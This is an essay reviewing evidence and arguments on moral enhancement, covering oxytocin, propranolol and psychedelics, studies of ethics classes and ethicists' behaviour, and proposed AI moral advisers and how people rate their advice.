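Oxytocin is a hormone involved in birth, breastfeeding and social attachment. Its moral reputation comes largely from the trust game. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee decides how much to return. In a 2005 experiment, investors who had taken oxytocin as a nasal spray sent more.

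By 2015, six studies had failed to replicate this result, according to the review *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*. In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) twice failed to reproduce a related result, in which people on oxytocin were less careful to seal an envelope of confidential information about themselves. The economist Ernst Fehr, senior author of the 2005 experiment, then joined a much larger replication with 677 men, described in *Oxytocin and Trust*. He and his co-authors concluded that the general claim that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". Two years later, Kudlek still cited oxytocin as promoting trust.

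The large replication contained a hint that oxytocin affects men who are distrustful to begin with. Fehr and three others tested this in a new experiment with a preregistered analysis plan. In 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust* that the spray raised trusting behaviour by roughly 15 percent among 359 such men. The domestic-violence result for sertraline needs the same kind of follow-up.

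More trust is not always a moral gain, since it also makes people easier to cheat, and oxytocin's benefits may not extend beyond one's own group. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* reports a meta-analysis which found that oxytocin raised trust in members of one's own group but not in outsiders. *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions* describes an experiment with dilemmas about killing one person to save several. The victim's race made no significant difference when people took a placebo, but on oxytocin they were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own. That is the wrong change if the aim is to make people care more about strangers. *Moral judgment and hormones* (Freitas and Osório, 2022) reviewed 20 studies of oxytocin, cortisol and testosterone and found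 a trend towards some link with moral judgement, which depended on the person and the setting.

### Propranolol and implicit bias

Propranolol slows the heart by blocking some of the effects of noradrenaline, and also dampens emotional responses. In *Propranolol reduces implicit negative racial bias*, Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues (2012) gave 36 white volunteers either a single dose of propranolol or a placebo, then an implicit association test, in which people sort faces and words with two keys. In some rounds black faces share a key with negative words, and in others with positive words. The slower someone is in the second kind of round compared with the first, the higher their bias score. The average score was 1.02 on placebo and 0.26 on propranolol, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations.

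With only 18 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.5 standard deviations. The two groups gave similar answers when asked directly how warmly they felt towards black people. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, the psychologist Chris Chambers urged "extreme caution" because the drug might have changed implicit responses in general, or acted only by slowing the heart.

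Even a solid effect on the test might do little to change behaviour. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies, mostly of brief, single-session procedures, with 87,418 participants in total. The procedures could shift implicit scores, but they generally produced trivial changes in behaviour, and the shifts in scores did not explain the behaviour changes that did occur. Propranolol also affects other moral responses. In *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (2013), Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues found that the same dose made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. A doctor who prescribed it to reduce prejudice would also be altering the patient's judgement about such harm.

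### Brain stimulation and psychedelics

Brain stimulation uses implanted electrodes, or currents or magnetic fields that pass through the skull. Kudlek mentions reports that it has reduced impulsiveness in psychopaths, helped treat addiction and improved self-control. These results are useful for patients, but more self-control does not by itself make someone a better person, since it can also help a person commit fraud. The evidence that brain stimulation improves people morally is thinner than the evidence for any of the drugs.

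Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, may work more indirectly, by giving people experiences that they then think about. Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, cite interviews with people who took psilocybin in a programme to stop smoking. One realised that being a smoker did not define her. Another said that the drug had not changed their values but had helped them remember and honour more of them. Gordon and colleagues also cite a double-blind study in which volunteers became more patient and caring. (People can usually tell whether they have taken a psychedelic, so a placebo does little to rule out the effects of expectation.)

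The direction of change is hard to control. Some users have kept authoritarian views after taking psychedelics, and others have become radicalised. The researchers Pace and Devenot therefore suggested that the drugs amplify what is already present in the person and the surroundings. Streicher, Register and colleagues (2025), in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, add that users may become more suggestible, and so more vulnerable to an unscrupulous therapist or a charismatic leader.

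### When more empathy is worse

Streicher and colleagues use misplaced empathy for abusers as an example of how strengthening an apparent virtue can make someone's conduct worse. Suppose a pupil accuses a teacher of abuse. The head teacher has worked with the accused man for years, and he sits in her office in tears while the pupil is at home. If a drug doubles her empathy, she may feel most of the increase for him. Feeling that she is being kind, she may believe him too readily or delay calling the police.

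Reducing aggression carries a similar risk. Harris and Sarah Chan asked whether Jasper Schuringa would have tackled the bomber on the Detroit flight if he had been averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the other passengers stayed in their seats out of fear rather than moral scruple, and that the citalopram evidence concerned harm to innocent people. This reply is fair for citalopram but would be less convincing for oxytocin. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports that oxytocin made people less willing to endorse deliberate harm, whatever the justification.

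Kudlek describes the more sophisticated aim of improving people's control over their empathy, so that they can tell when it is appropriate and feel it or hold it back accordingly. The head teacher would benefit from this. But such control is close to good judgement, and nobody has shown that a drug can produce it. A drug that did so by improving thinking in general would be a cognitive enhancer, with the dangers that Persson and Savulescu warned about in 2008.

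### The freedom to do wrong

Harris objects that biological enhancement would take away the "freedom to fall", the ability to choose wrongly. He also thinks extra sympathy is unnecessary, because it is enough to know which act is right and that one ought to do it. Persson and Savulescu answer that this leaves out weakness of will, which Harris admits is a problem and proposes to treat by "stiffening the sinews". They take that phrase to be a metaphor for strengthening motivation, which is what they advocate.

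None of the drugs above removes anyone's freedom in Harris's sense. Crockett's volunteers on citalopram could still accept money in exchange for shocks to a stranger, but they asked for more. Persson and Savulescu also point out that having more sympathy than men does not make women less free.

To test the objection in its purest form, they imagined the God Machine, which Harris calls horrific. This computer monitors every human mind. When someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds without their ever noticing. It does not prevent petty theft or tax evasion.

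Part of the reply uses an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In the example, a woman weighs the reasons and decides to do the right thing, unaware that a mechanism in her brain would have stepped in if she had been about to decide otherwise. The mechanism never steps in, so her reasoning is the same as it would have been without it, and she seems to deserve the same praise. Harris compares her to a person who is not free to leave a room because the door is locked, though the person doesn't know it. Persson and Savulescu accept that the person cannot leave, but say that a person who stays out of choice stays freely.

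This works well for everyone the machine leaves alone, but not for the man whose mind it changes. He believes he reconsidered on his own, but a computer did it for him, so he deserves no credit. Persson and Savulescu can accept this because they do not count a mechanism that leaves people's motives unchanged as moral enhancement.

They defend the machine itself mainly by pointing to its benefit to victims. Harris objects that it would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. They reply that people could still learn from small wrongs, and that whatever a torturer learns is not worth the harm to the victim. Harris compares life under the machine to slavery, while they compare it to life under law. They admit that the machine restricts people more than law does, because people can break a law. They are clearly right if the only question is whether the freedom to torture is worth having.

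Harris raises a stronger objection when he asks who would regulate the machine. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases, while some acts would stay on the forbidden list permanently. If members of the assembly were about to vote to take torture off the list, the machine would change their minds too. Whoever drew up the original list would then have power over every later legislature, and a mistake in the permanent part of the list would be very hard to correct. Persson and Savulescu doubt that anyone will build such a machine in the foreseeable future, if ever.

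### Compulsory and covert treatment

A voluntary programme will tend to miss the people who most need it, and the sertraline trial gives some evidence of this. The men who started the run-in but never reached the main trial had more previous offences and higher anger scores than those who continued, and more of them had been in juvenile detention. In the following year 32.9 percent of them committed a violent offence, compared with about 22.5 percent in the main trial. Men who never volunteered at all may have been more dangerous still. This gap is serious because a few people could cause most of the harm in a catastrophe.

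In 2008 Persson and Savulescu argued that moral enhancement should be compulsory, a position they later dropped. The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield has argued that if enhancement ought to be compulsory, it ought to be covert. He thinks compulsory enhancement would be a public health measure, and that a covert programme would interfere less with people's liberty and autonomy than an open one.

The argument leaves out how secrecy limits people's ability to object. People cannot report a side effect of a drug they do not know they are taking, or vote out a government for giving it to them. This matters a good deal when the drug might make users favour their own race. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 publications and found that the debate had paid remarkably little attention to safety and side effects, and that many contributors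 overestimated what was feasible.

Open compulsion has practical problems too. Daily tablets only work if people cooperate in taking them, which is why Butler and colleagues suggest studying long-acting injections. Compulsion would also require public agreement on what counts as moral improvement, and officials fit to decide who needs it.

### Does help cheapen the achievement?

Gordon and colleagues examine a different objection, that moral improvement loses value if it comes too easily. They imagine two women, Alison and Beth, who are both quick to anger, petty, xenophobic and dishonest. Alison spends years working on her character. Beth takes a pill and ends up with exactly the same dispositions as Alison. Many people feel that only Alison has achieved something, just as a climber achieves something that a helicopter passenger to the same summit does not.

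The objection assumes that a technical aid replaces the user's own effort. Gordon and colleagues accept this for Beth's pill, which they call "determinative" because it produces the result without her effort. They deny it for "facilitative" aids, which help only if the user makes an effort too. Someone who takes psilocybin still has to reflect on the experience and practise acting differently. Someone who sees the world from a refugee child's position in virtual reality still has to think about its implications. In an experiment, one such film did not directly raise empathy, though viewers' moral reasoning changed. Gordon and colleagues also classify AI as facilitative when it questions users about their reasons and leaves the decision to them.

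The line is not always clear. A man with attention deficit disorder who takes Ritalin and stops flying into rages has done little to earn his calmness, but he can now stop and think, and may deserve credit for what he does next. The value of the achievement is also only one consideration. Gordon and colleagues ask how many people should be mistreated while Alison takes her time, and it is plausible that none should. If Beth's pill existed and worked, her victims would have good reason to want her to take it.

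### Seven criteria for moral enhancement

Kudlek proposes three standards for biological enhancement: it should be coherent and effective, respect basic moral values, and be compatible with equality and justice. Seven narrower criteria make it easier to compare different means of enhancement.

| Criterion | Question | Biological means so far |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect | How much does conduct improve? | Sizeable in some laboratory tasks; no difference in violent offending in ReINVEST |
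| Precision | Does it change only what needs changing? | Poor: citalopram raises aversion to one's own pain too, and oxytocin may favour the in-group |
| Durability | Does the improvement last? | Mostly unknown, since most experiments tested a single dose; some reports of lasting change after psychedelics |
| Reversibility | Can the person undo it? | Good for ordinary tablets; doubtful for genetic changes or a transforming psychedelic experience |
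| Consent | Does the person agree freely and with knowledge of the effects? | Possible for volunteers; absent from compulsory or covert schemes |
| Use of the person's own reasons | Does it work through the person's understanding? | Weak for most drugs; stronger for psychedelics with guided reflection |
| Reach | Can it reach enough people, including those who pose most danger? | Tablets are easy to distribute, but the most dangerous people are likely to refuse or stop taking them |

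Some of these criteria conflict. A genetic change might last a lifetime, but a person who regretted it could not reverse it. Compulsory treatment reaches more people but overrides consent. Precision matters more as reach grows, because a doctor could spot and correct a side effect in one patient, but the same side effect in millions of people would change a whole society's attitudes.

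## Does more reflection make people act better?

Most of the drugs in these experiments changed people's responses without giving them any reasons. Reflection works through reasons, and anything meant to encourage it, whether a teacher, a diary or a computer program, depends on two assumptions: that reflecting improves people's moral judgement, and that people with better judgement then behave better. Either assumption could turn out to be false for Anna, who promised her brother money for a holiday. Psychologists and philosophers have tested both on students, diarists and professors of ethics, without using AI.

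### Seeing one's own problems from a distance

Psychologists who study wisdom mostly grade how people reason rather than what they conclude, because problems such as family quarrels have no established correct answer. The psychologist Igor Grossmann uses "wise reasoning" to mean recognising the limits of one's knowledge, expecting that circumstances may change, considering other people's viewpoints and looking for a compromise.

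People seem to reason more wisely about other people's troubles than about their own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, named this pattern after the biblical king who advised others well but managed his own life badly. They asked 104 students to imagine either that their own partner had slept with a close friend, or that this had happened to their best friend. Students who imagined the friend's situation reasoned more wisely, and whose problem it was accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. In a second experiment, students who thought about their own case in the third person, using their own name and asking "why is she feeling this way?", did about as well as students who thought about a friend. In a third, people between 60 and 80 showed the same gap as people between 20 and 40.

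*Training for Wisdom* (Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues, 2021) tested the technique on real experiences rather than an imagined betrayal. For four weeks, 149 people in Ontario kept a diary of their social experiences, half writing in the first person and half in the third. Before and after, each wrote about a recent conflict in their lives, and two raters scored the accounts for wise reasoning without knowing who had kept which diary. Wise reasoning increased among the third-person writers compared with the first-person writers. A week-long experiment gave the same result, and the two experiments had 555 participants in total. Grossmann called the gains "incremental shifts" in the Association for Psychological Science's *Training to Wisely Navigate Social Conflicts*.

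This is decent evidence that a simple exercise changes how people think about their conflicts. Whether it improves their judgement depends on how far one trusts the scoring. In one of the infidelity experiments, students scored as wiser if they agreed that a person in this position should generally put the relationship's well-being above their own interests. That is sometimes wise, but it can also lead people to stay with someone who mistreats them. The raters scored what the diarists wrote, but nobody checked how the diarists then treated the other person in the quarrel.

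Distance can also help in politics. *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership* describes an experiment in which Kross and Grossmann asked Americans with polarised views to think about the election of a president they opposed. Those who imagined themselves as citizens of Iceland were humbler about what they knew, and more willing to join a discussion with people from both parties, than those who thought about it as Americans. Willingness to talk is a small step towards better collective choice.

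### What an ethics course changes

Ethics teachers aim at judgement more directly. *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework* (Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues, 2025) compared 67 students who had taken a university course on technology ethics with 315 who had not. Each student imagined developing products such as facial recognition software, then rated how strongly they saw a moral issue on a seven-point scale. Those who had taken the course averaged 5.8, compared with 5.2 for the others. The course-takers also said they would deliberate more, rely less on intuition and consult people with different perspectives. But students who choose an ethics course may already care more about ethics. Foster-Hanson and colleagues had planned to compare the same students before and after, but only 33 from the course completed both surveys.

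They also cite earlier work by Oktar and others, who found that students on an ethics course changed their minds about controversies such as abortion and eating meat. The students who reported relying less on intuition as the term went on were the most likely to change, but those who reported deliberating more were not. This casts doubt on the idea that the arguments changed their minds, though people are poor at reporting how they reached an opinion.

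The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks people reach most moral conclusions by quick intuition and then reason to defend them, much as a lawyer argues for a client. Anna, for example, feels that her brother should have his holiday. When a friend asks why, she replies that we owe more to those close to us. The principle may be sound, but she looked for it to defend what she already felt. If most moral reasoning works this way, a tool that helps people reflect will mainly give them better arguments for the views they already hold.

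Haidt calls the opposing faith in reason "the rationalist delusion". In *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013) think that the conduct of professional ethicists challenges this faith.

### How ethics professors behave

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust spent several years studying whether professional ethicists behave better than their colleagues. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011), they set out four possible effects of moral reflection. It might improve both people's views and their conduct, or change neither. It might lead people to adjust their views to fit what they do anyway, and at worst give them an excuse, as when someone argues himself into stealing a library book. Or it might lead people to moral truths that they then fail to act on.

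In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) combined 17 comparisons between ethicists and other philosophers. Over all observations, ethicists fell short of the relevant norm 20.8 percent of the time and other philosophers 21.1 percent. In one test, professors received more than 3,000 emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62 percent of theirs, other philosophers 59 percent and professors in other departments 58 percent, differences small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists voted as often as the others. At conferences, 17 percent of the audience at ethics sessions left their cups behind, compared with 18 percent at other sessions. Obscure ethics books were more likely to be missing from university libraries than other philosophy books (8.5 percent of those off the shelf, compared with 5.7 percent).

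Many of these norms are a poor test of reflection, since nobody needs to read Kant to carry out a coffee cup. Meat and charity are better tests, because there the ethicists held different views. In a survey of 573 professors, 60 percent of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45 percent of other philosophers and 19 percent of professors in other fields. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, against 33 percent of the other philosophers and 45 percent of the rest. (Ethicists were somewhat more likely to say they ate none in a normal week, so reflection may have converted a few.)

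In Schwitzgebel and Rust's survey of professors, two thirds of the ethicists said they had given at least 3 percent of their income to charity in the previous year, compared with 42 percent of other philosophers. But when Schwitzgebel and Rust offered half the professors a $10 donation to charity for completing the survey, the offer did not raise the response rate among ethicists. It raised the rate only among the other philosophers, the group that reported giving least, and that effect barely reached statistical significance.

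These findings count against the optimists, but they don't fit Haidt's picture very well either. People who adjust their principles to suit their habits should end up with principles and habits that agree, yet the ethicists' agreed no better than other people's. Across the whole survey, the correlation between professors' moral views and their behaviour was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for the rest, too close to tell apart. An ethicist who condemns eating meat but still eats it has not adjusted the principle to suit the habit. At least on meat, the findings best fit the possibility that reflection changes people's views but leaves most of their conduct unchanged.

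This comparison cannot separate the effects of studying ethics from the character of the people who choose to study it. Some may have become ethicists because they found it hard to behave well, and they might have behaved worse without ethics. Later surveys of professors in German-speaking countries and in China have the same limitation. They found broadly the same pattern, although German-speaking ethicists were more likely to be vegetarian.

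### A class on eating meat

Schwitzgebel then worked with the philosophers Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer on *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020). Singer is the best-known philosophical advocate of vegetarianism. The three divided 1,332 students at the University of California, Riverside into two groups. One group read a ten-page article against eating meat, discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a video with footage from factory farms. The other did the same with an article on charitable giving. Cokelet and Singer predicted that the first group would buy less meat, and Schwitzgebel predicted no detectable difference.

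The three obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, covering 495 of the students. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99 to leave out most drinks and snacks. Before the class, 52 percent of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure was 45 percent in the meat group and still 52 percent in the charity group, so Schwitzgebel had been wrong. They found only one likely convert to vegetarianism, so the fall seems to have come from many students each buying a little less meat. It lasted at least several weeks.

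The experiment had some limitations. Teaching assistants chose which topic to teach, and all those who chose meat were vegetarians. A second measure, a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, showed no effect, with 10 percent of each group choosing a meal without meat, but only a third of the students used the voucher.

A second experiment dealt with some of these problems. In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), most of the teaching assistants ate meat, and only half the classes saw the film. Meat fell from 51 to 42 percent of the larger purchases, but did not change among a comparison group of students outside the course. The fall was about the same whether or not the teaching assistant was vegetarian. This time the purchase data covered only 113 of the 730 students in the classes, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

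The students' opinions also changed. Before the second class, 37 percent agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, and afterwards 54 percent did, with or without the film. The researchers chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think people should eat less of this meat, which gives some reason to count the change as an improvement. But the students had read only one side, even if they discussed both, and a good article defending meat-eating might have moved them the other way.

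Arguments can also fail or backfire. In the first experiment, students who had read Singer's argument against spending on luxuries were less inclined to avoid them than students who had not.

### From opinion to purchase

A change in a student's opinion did not reliably predict a change in what they bought for lunch. In the first experiment, the correlation between thinking meat unethical and buying it was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases.

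A rough calculation from the second experiment's figures supports the same conclusion. After the class, 35 percent of the larger purchases by students who thought meat unethical included meat, compared with 50 percent for other students, a gap of 15 points. The share of students who thought meat unethical had risen by 17 percentage points. If adopting that view lowers a student's rate of meat purchases by the full 15 points, the change in opinion would lower the overall rate by 0.17 × 15, or about 2.6 points. The rate actually fell by about 9 points. The estimate is crude because it leaves out students who came to hold an existing opinion more firmly, but it suggests that much of the change in behavior did not come from students changing their stated views.

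Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that facts and arguments, emotion, and other people's example could all have contributed. A student who already disapproved of factory farming might have left the class with a definite plan to order the vegetarian option the next day. Another might have found ham less appetising. The second experiment offered some evidence of social influence. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. Overall, 39 percent pledged, but the rate ranged from 5 percent in one class to 79 percent in another. In one room, a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

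This may also explain why students changed and ethicists mostly did not. An ethicist eats with colleagues who have not spent years on the arguments, and may conform to them. A student in a discussion group sees classmates taking the question seriously. Haidt's theory allows for this as well, since he thinks people seldom argue themselves out of an intuition but can give one another new ones. The primatologist Jane Goodall became a vegetarian after reading Singer's book *Animal Liberation*, and so did Ingrid Newkirk, who went on to co-found the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. An argument that leaves most of its readers' dinners unchanged can still matter if one reader starts an organisation. (Such stories come from people for whom the argument worked, so they say nothing about how often it does.)

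It is less clear how long the effects last. The 2023 article describes an experiment by Jalil and others in which economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and health. Meat fell from about 58 to 54 percent of their purchases, then gradually returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year. A later analysis of a climate lesson for students, covering more than 100,000 meals, found a fall of 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years.

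Outside the classroom the evidence is more discouraging. Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021) ran three randomised experiments with a 20-minute film, reported in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*. Viewers' intentions changed a great deal, but what they ate did not. Researchers at the Humane and Sustainable Food Lab pooled the most rigorous trials in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* and concluded that no approach is well validated for reducing consumption of meat and animal products as a whole. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticised the researchers' handling of missing data and their exclusion of small studies. Their conclusion may therefore not be final, but it is still a reason not to generalise from one university.

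The link from reflection to judgement therefore has reasonable support, if "judgement" means how people reason and what they say they believe. A single class shifted stated opinion by about 15 percentage points. The link from judgement to action is much weaker. The best experiments found a fall of six to nine percentage points in one kind of purchase, and that change only required ordering a different sandwich, which is easier than giving up a holiday. Tests of AI programs that question their users should record what users do afterwards, because questionnaire answers are a poor guide to behaviour. A person talking to a chatbot alone also lacks classmates, who may have contributed to the effect of the class.

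## AI systems that give moral advice

An artificial moral adviser is an AI system that tells a user which option best fits certain moral standards, usually the user's own. It is designed for decisions made with little time or information. Someone ordering lunch, for example, has about a minute and may not know how the restaurant's chickens lived, whereas the students in the meat experiments had a teacher, an article and most of an hour.

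### The ideal observer

The model for such an adviser comes from the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of what moral statements mean. Firth held that to call an act right is, roughly, to say that an "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. This imaginary observer knows every non-moral fact and can keep them all in mind at once. The observer has no personal stake, is free of distorting emotion, reaches the same verdict in the same circumstances, and is otherwise a normal human being.

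Critics objected that nobody fits this description. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) reply that software could come closer to it than people do. Savulescu and Persson had earlier argued for moral enhancement by drugs, and in 2015 Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed a "moral AI". In *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022) describe two of its functions. It would monitor conditions that make people reason badly, such as stress or lack of sleep, and ask users questions, such as whether they would feel ashamed of their choice afterwards.

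Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict, whereas Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser gives conditional ones, such as "if you want to reduce animal suffering, then you ought to eat at this restaurant." They chose this form partly to respect people's autonomy and partly because no computer can gather every fact, and the user's values determine which facts are relevant. The adviser can therefore apply a person's principles impartially, but it is not impartial about the principles themselves, and it will put the user's own interests first if told to.

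### One lunch, step by step

O'Neill and colleagues imagine a woman called Flora ordering at a restaurant after her friends have been arguing about food and the climate. She can have local roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon or vegan quinoa. She cares about animals and the environment, but she doesn't know which dish is best.

An AI adviser first has to learn its user's principles. It could give the user a questionnaire, ask for verdicts on sample cases and work out the rules behind them, or infer values from what the user usually buys. For example, a user named Flora might say that animal welfare should count for 50 percent of the decision, the climate for 30 percent and her own enjoyment for 20 percent.

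It then gathers facts about how the animals lived, whether fish feel pain and how each dish affects the climate. Flora may wrongly believe, for example, that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon.

The next step is to check each dish against her principles. A simple way is to give the dish a mark out of ten on each principle, multiply each mark by that principle's weight and add up the results. The marks here are invented.

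| Dish | Animals (50%) | Climate (30%) | Enjoyment (20%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roast beef | 5 | 0 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Chicken | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3.7 |
| Salmon | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5.4 |
| Quinoa | 10 | 9 | 3 | 8.3 |

The adviser also looks for inconsistency and bias. Flora feels more sympathy for cows than for chickens and regards this as a bias, so it could point out that the chicken probably had a worse life than the cow. Giubilini and Savulescu also propose adding sensors that warn users about their physical state. One study linked low blood sugar to aggression between spouses, so a device that measured blood sugar might suggest putting off an argument until the user has eaten.

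Finally, the adviser recommends the quinoa and preferably ranks the other dishes below it, so that Flora can see what she would be giving up.

The result depends almost entirely on the weights. Flora usually orders whatever sounds most appetising, so if the program had inferred her values from her past orders, it might have given enjoyment 80 percent and the other two standards 10 percent each. The beef would then win with 8.5, and the quinoa would come last with 4.3. Weights also cannot express every kind of principle. A strict vegetarian, for example, rules out three of the dishes before any scores are added up, rather than giving animals a high percentage.

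Some of the advice will be unwelcome. In Giubilini and Savulescu's example, a user wants to help others as effectively and impartially as possible, so the adviser tells them to give away most of their income. The user might accept this, give a third instead, or decide that the principle was wrong. Anna faced the same choice over her brother's holiday. Giubilini and Savulescu think such conflicts help people towards reflective equilibrium.

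Flora can ignore, question or delete the adviser, which makes it easier to reverse than a genetic change and more precise than citalopram. O'Neill and colleagues separate three ways in which people fall short of their own standards: they fail to act on their values, misapply them, or hold the wrong ones. An adviser like Flora's mainly helps with the second, by improving her judgement. She may agree with its advice to avoid beef but order it anyway, much as many ethicists do.

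### Advisers that learn a user's values

Few people could state their values as percentages, and values change. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes iSAGE, a language model trained further on one person's writings, social media posts, conversations about moral problems and perhaps records of behaviour. Users would see a prediction of what someone with their history would probably do, with its confidence level and the evidence used to make it.

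In one example of how iSAGE could work, a woman called Alex cares deeply about her family but has taken a job with long hours and a lot of travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting her parents less often, and suggests video calls. It also tells her that her career seems to have become more important to her than her family over the past year. Alex can then decide whether she wants that.

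Nobody has built iSAGE, and its designers list several dangers. A committed environmentalist who learns how far they fall short of their own ideals might give up. The system would also detect only what leaves a digital trace. For example, a user's calendar would not show that she thinks about her parents every evening.

Alex's case also raises what Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls the Anchoring Problem. If someone's conduct drifts from their stated values, should the adviser follow the change or hold them to what they said before? Lang imagines an adviser that models its user both as they are and as they want to be, and gives advice meant to close the gap. A lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat that a generous host has cooked. The adviser reminds him of his ideal, and he replies that it isn't his ideal. The model may have been wrong from the start,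 he may have changed his mind, or he may be making excuses because the food smells good.

An AI adviser that always accepts what a user says about his values will endorse every excuse, but one that never does will hold him to values he has outgrown. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which user and adviser each have to give reasons, and a sudden, major change of values needs a better explanation than a small one. This is sensible, and roughly what a good friend does. But a genuine change of values can sound identical to a clever excuse, and a friend has evidence beyond what the user says, such as his facial expression.

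Lang places co-reasoning between flattery and taking over the user's judgement. The most ambitious proposals would take it over. The philosopher Eric Dietrich, for example, would hand moral decisions to machines completely. Whether an adviser supports or replaces judgement depends on its use as well as its design. The same software supports Flora's judgement if she reads the marks and disputes the one for salmon, but replaces it if she orders whatever is at the top of the list. For this reason, some philosophers prefer Socratic assistants, which ask questions and recommend nothing.

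### How people rate the advice

Chatbots already give moral advice, and people who don't know its source rate it highly. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's answers to the same 20 dilemmas in The Ethicist, his New York Times column. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of his replies as a guide to style. The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. They found the two sources about equally useful, but when they had to choose, they preferred the AI's advice 57 percent of the time. The experts chose it 55.5 percent of the time, but only 11 of them were asked to choose, so that figure could easily be due to chance. Danica Dillion and colleagues found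 that people rated advice from a later model, GPT-4o, above Appiah's.

People were less likely to prefer AI advice when they knew its source. In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues asked one group whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or an AI, without showing them any advice. This group chose the AI for 27 percent of the dilemmas. A second group read both answers with labels and preferred the AI's in 47 percent of cases, while a third read them without labels and preferred the AI's in 54 percent. The rise from 27 to 47 percent is hard to interpret because the first group chose whose advice they would want and the second chose the more useful answer. The gap between 47 and 54 percent is a cleaner measure of prejudice against AI, and it is fairly small.

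None of this shows that the advice was right. A reader can find an answer useful because it is clear, kind or close to what they already thought. Appiah's advice may also be wrong, so matching his column shows only that a model can write advice that people value as much as a respected philosopher's. Testing whether models reason well about morality requires other methods.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025), the adviser's label had a larger effect on trust. In the first of four experiments, 1,008 people read advice about dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. They trusted an AI adviser less than a human expert who gave the same advice, and said they would blame someone more for following the AI's advice. Even when they agreed with the advice, they expected to disagree more with an AI than with a human in future.

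Participants also distrusted some utilitarian advice (advice to do whatever has the best consequences overall), whether it came from a human or an AI. They trusted an adviser less for recommending that someone smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding a group in hiding. When the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas away from several patients towards one person, they trusted the utilitarian adviser more, mostly because they agreed with the advice. After Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants had more trust in advisers who advised against sacrificing anyone in both kinds of case. PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* describes a partial exception, in which people credited a competent-sounding chatbot with more moral agency when it recommended a utilitarian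 trade-off in a serious case.

This complicates the hope that an adviser will correct the biases that Persson and Savulescu describe, because advice to count distant strangers equally is also utilitarian in spirit, though far less repellent than advice to smother a baby.

People seem more willing to accept AI for checking whether conduct follows moral rules than for making moral decisions. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) found this in an experiment with 302 people. Of those who considered the checking role, 35 percent mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18 percent of those who considered the deciding role. A participant in a military field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Flora supplies the morals herself, so her adviser is largely a checker, and people may accept it more easily for that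 reason.

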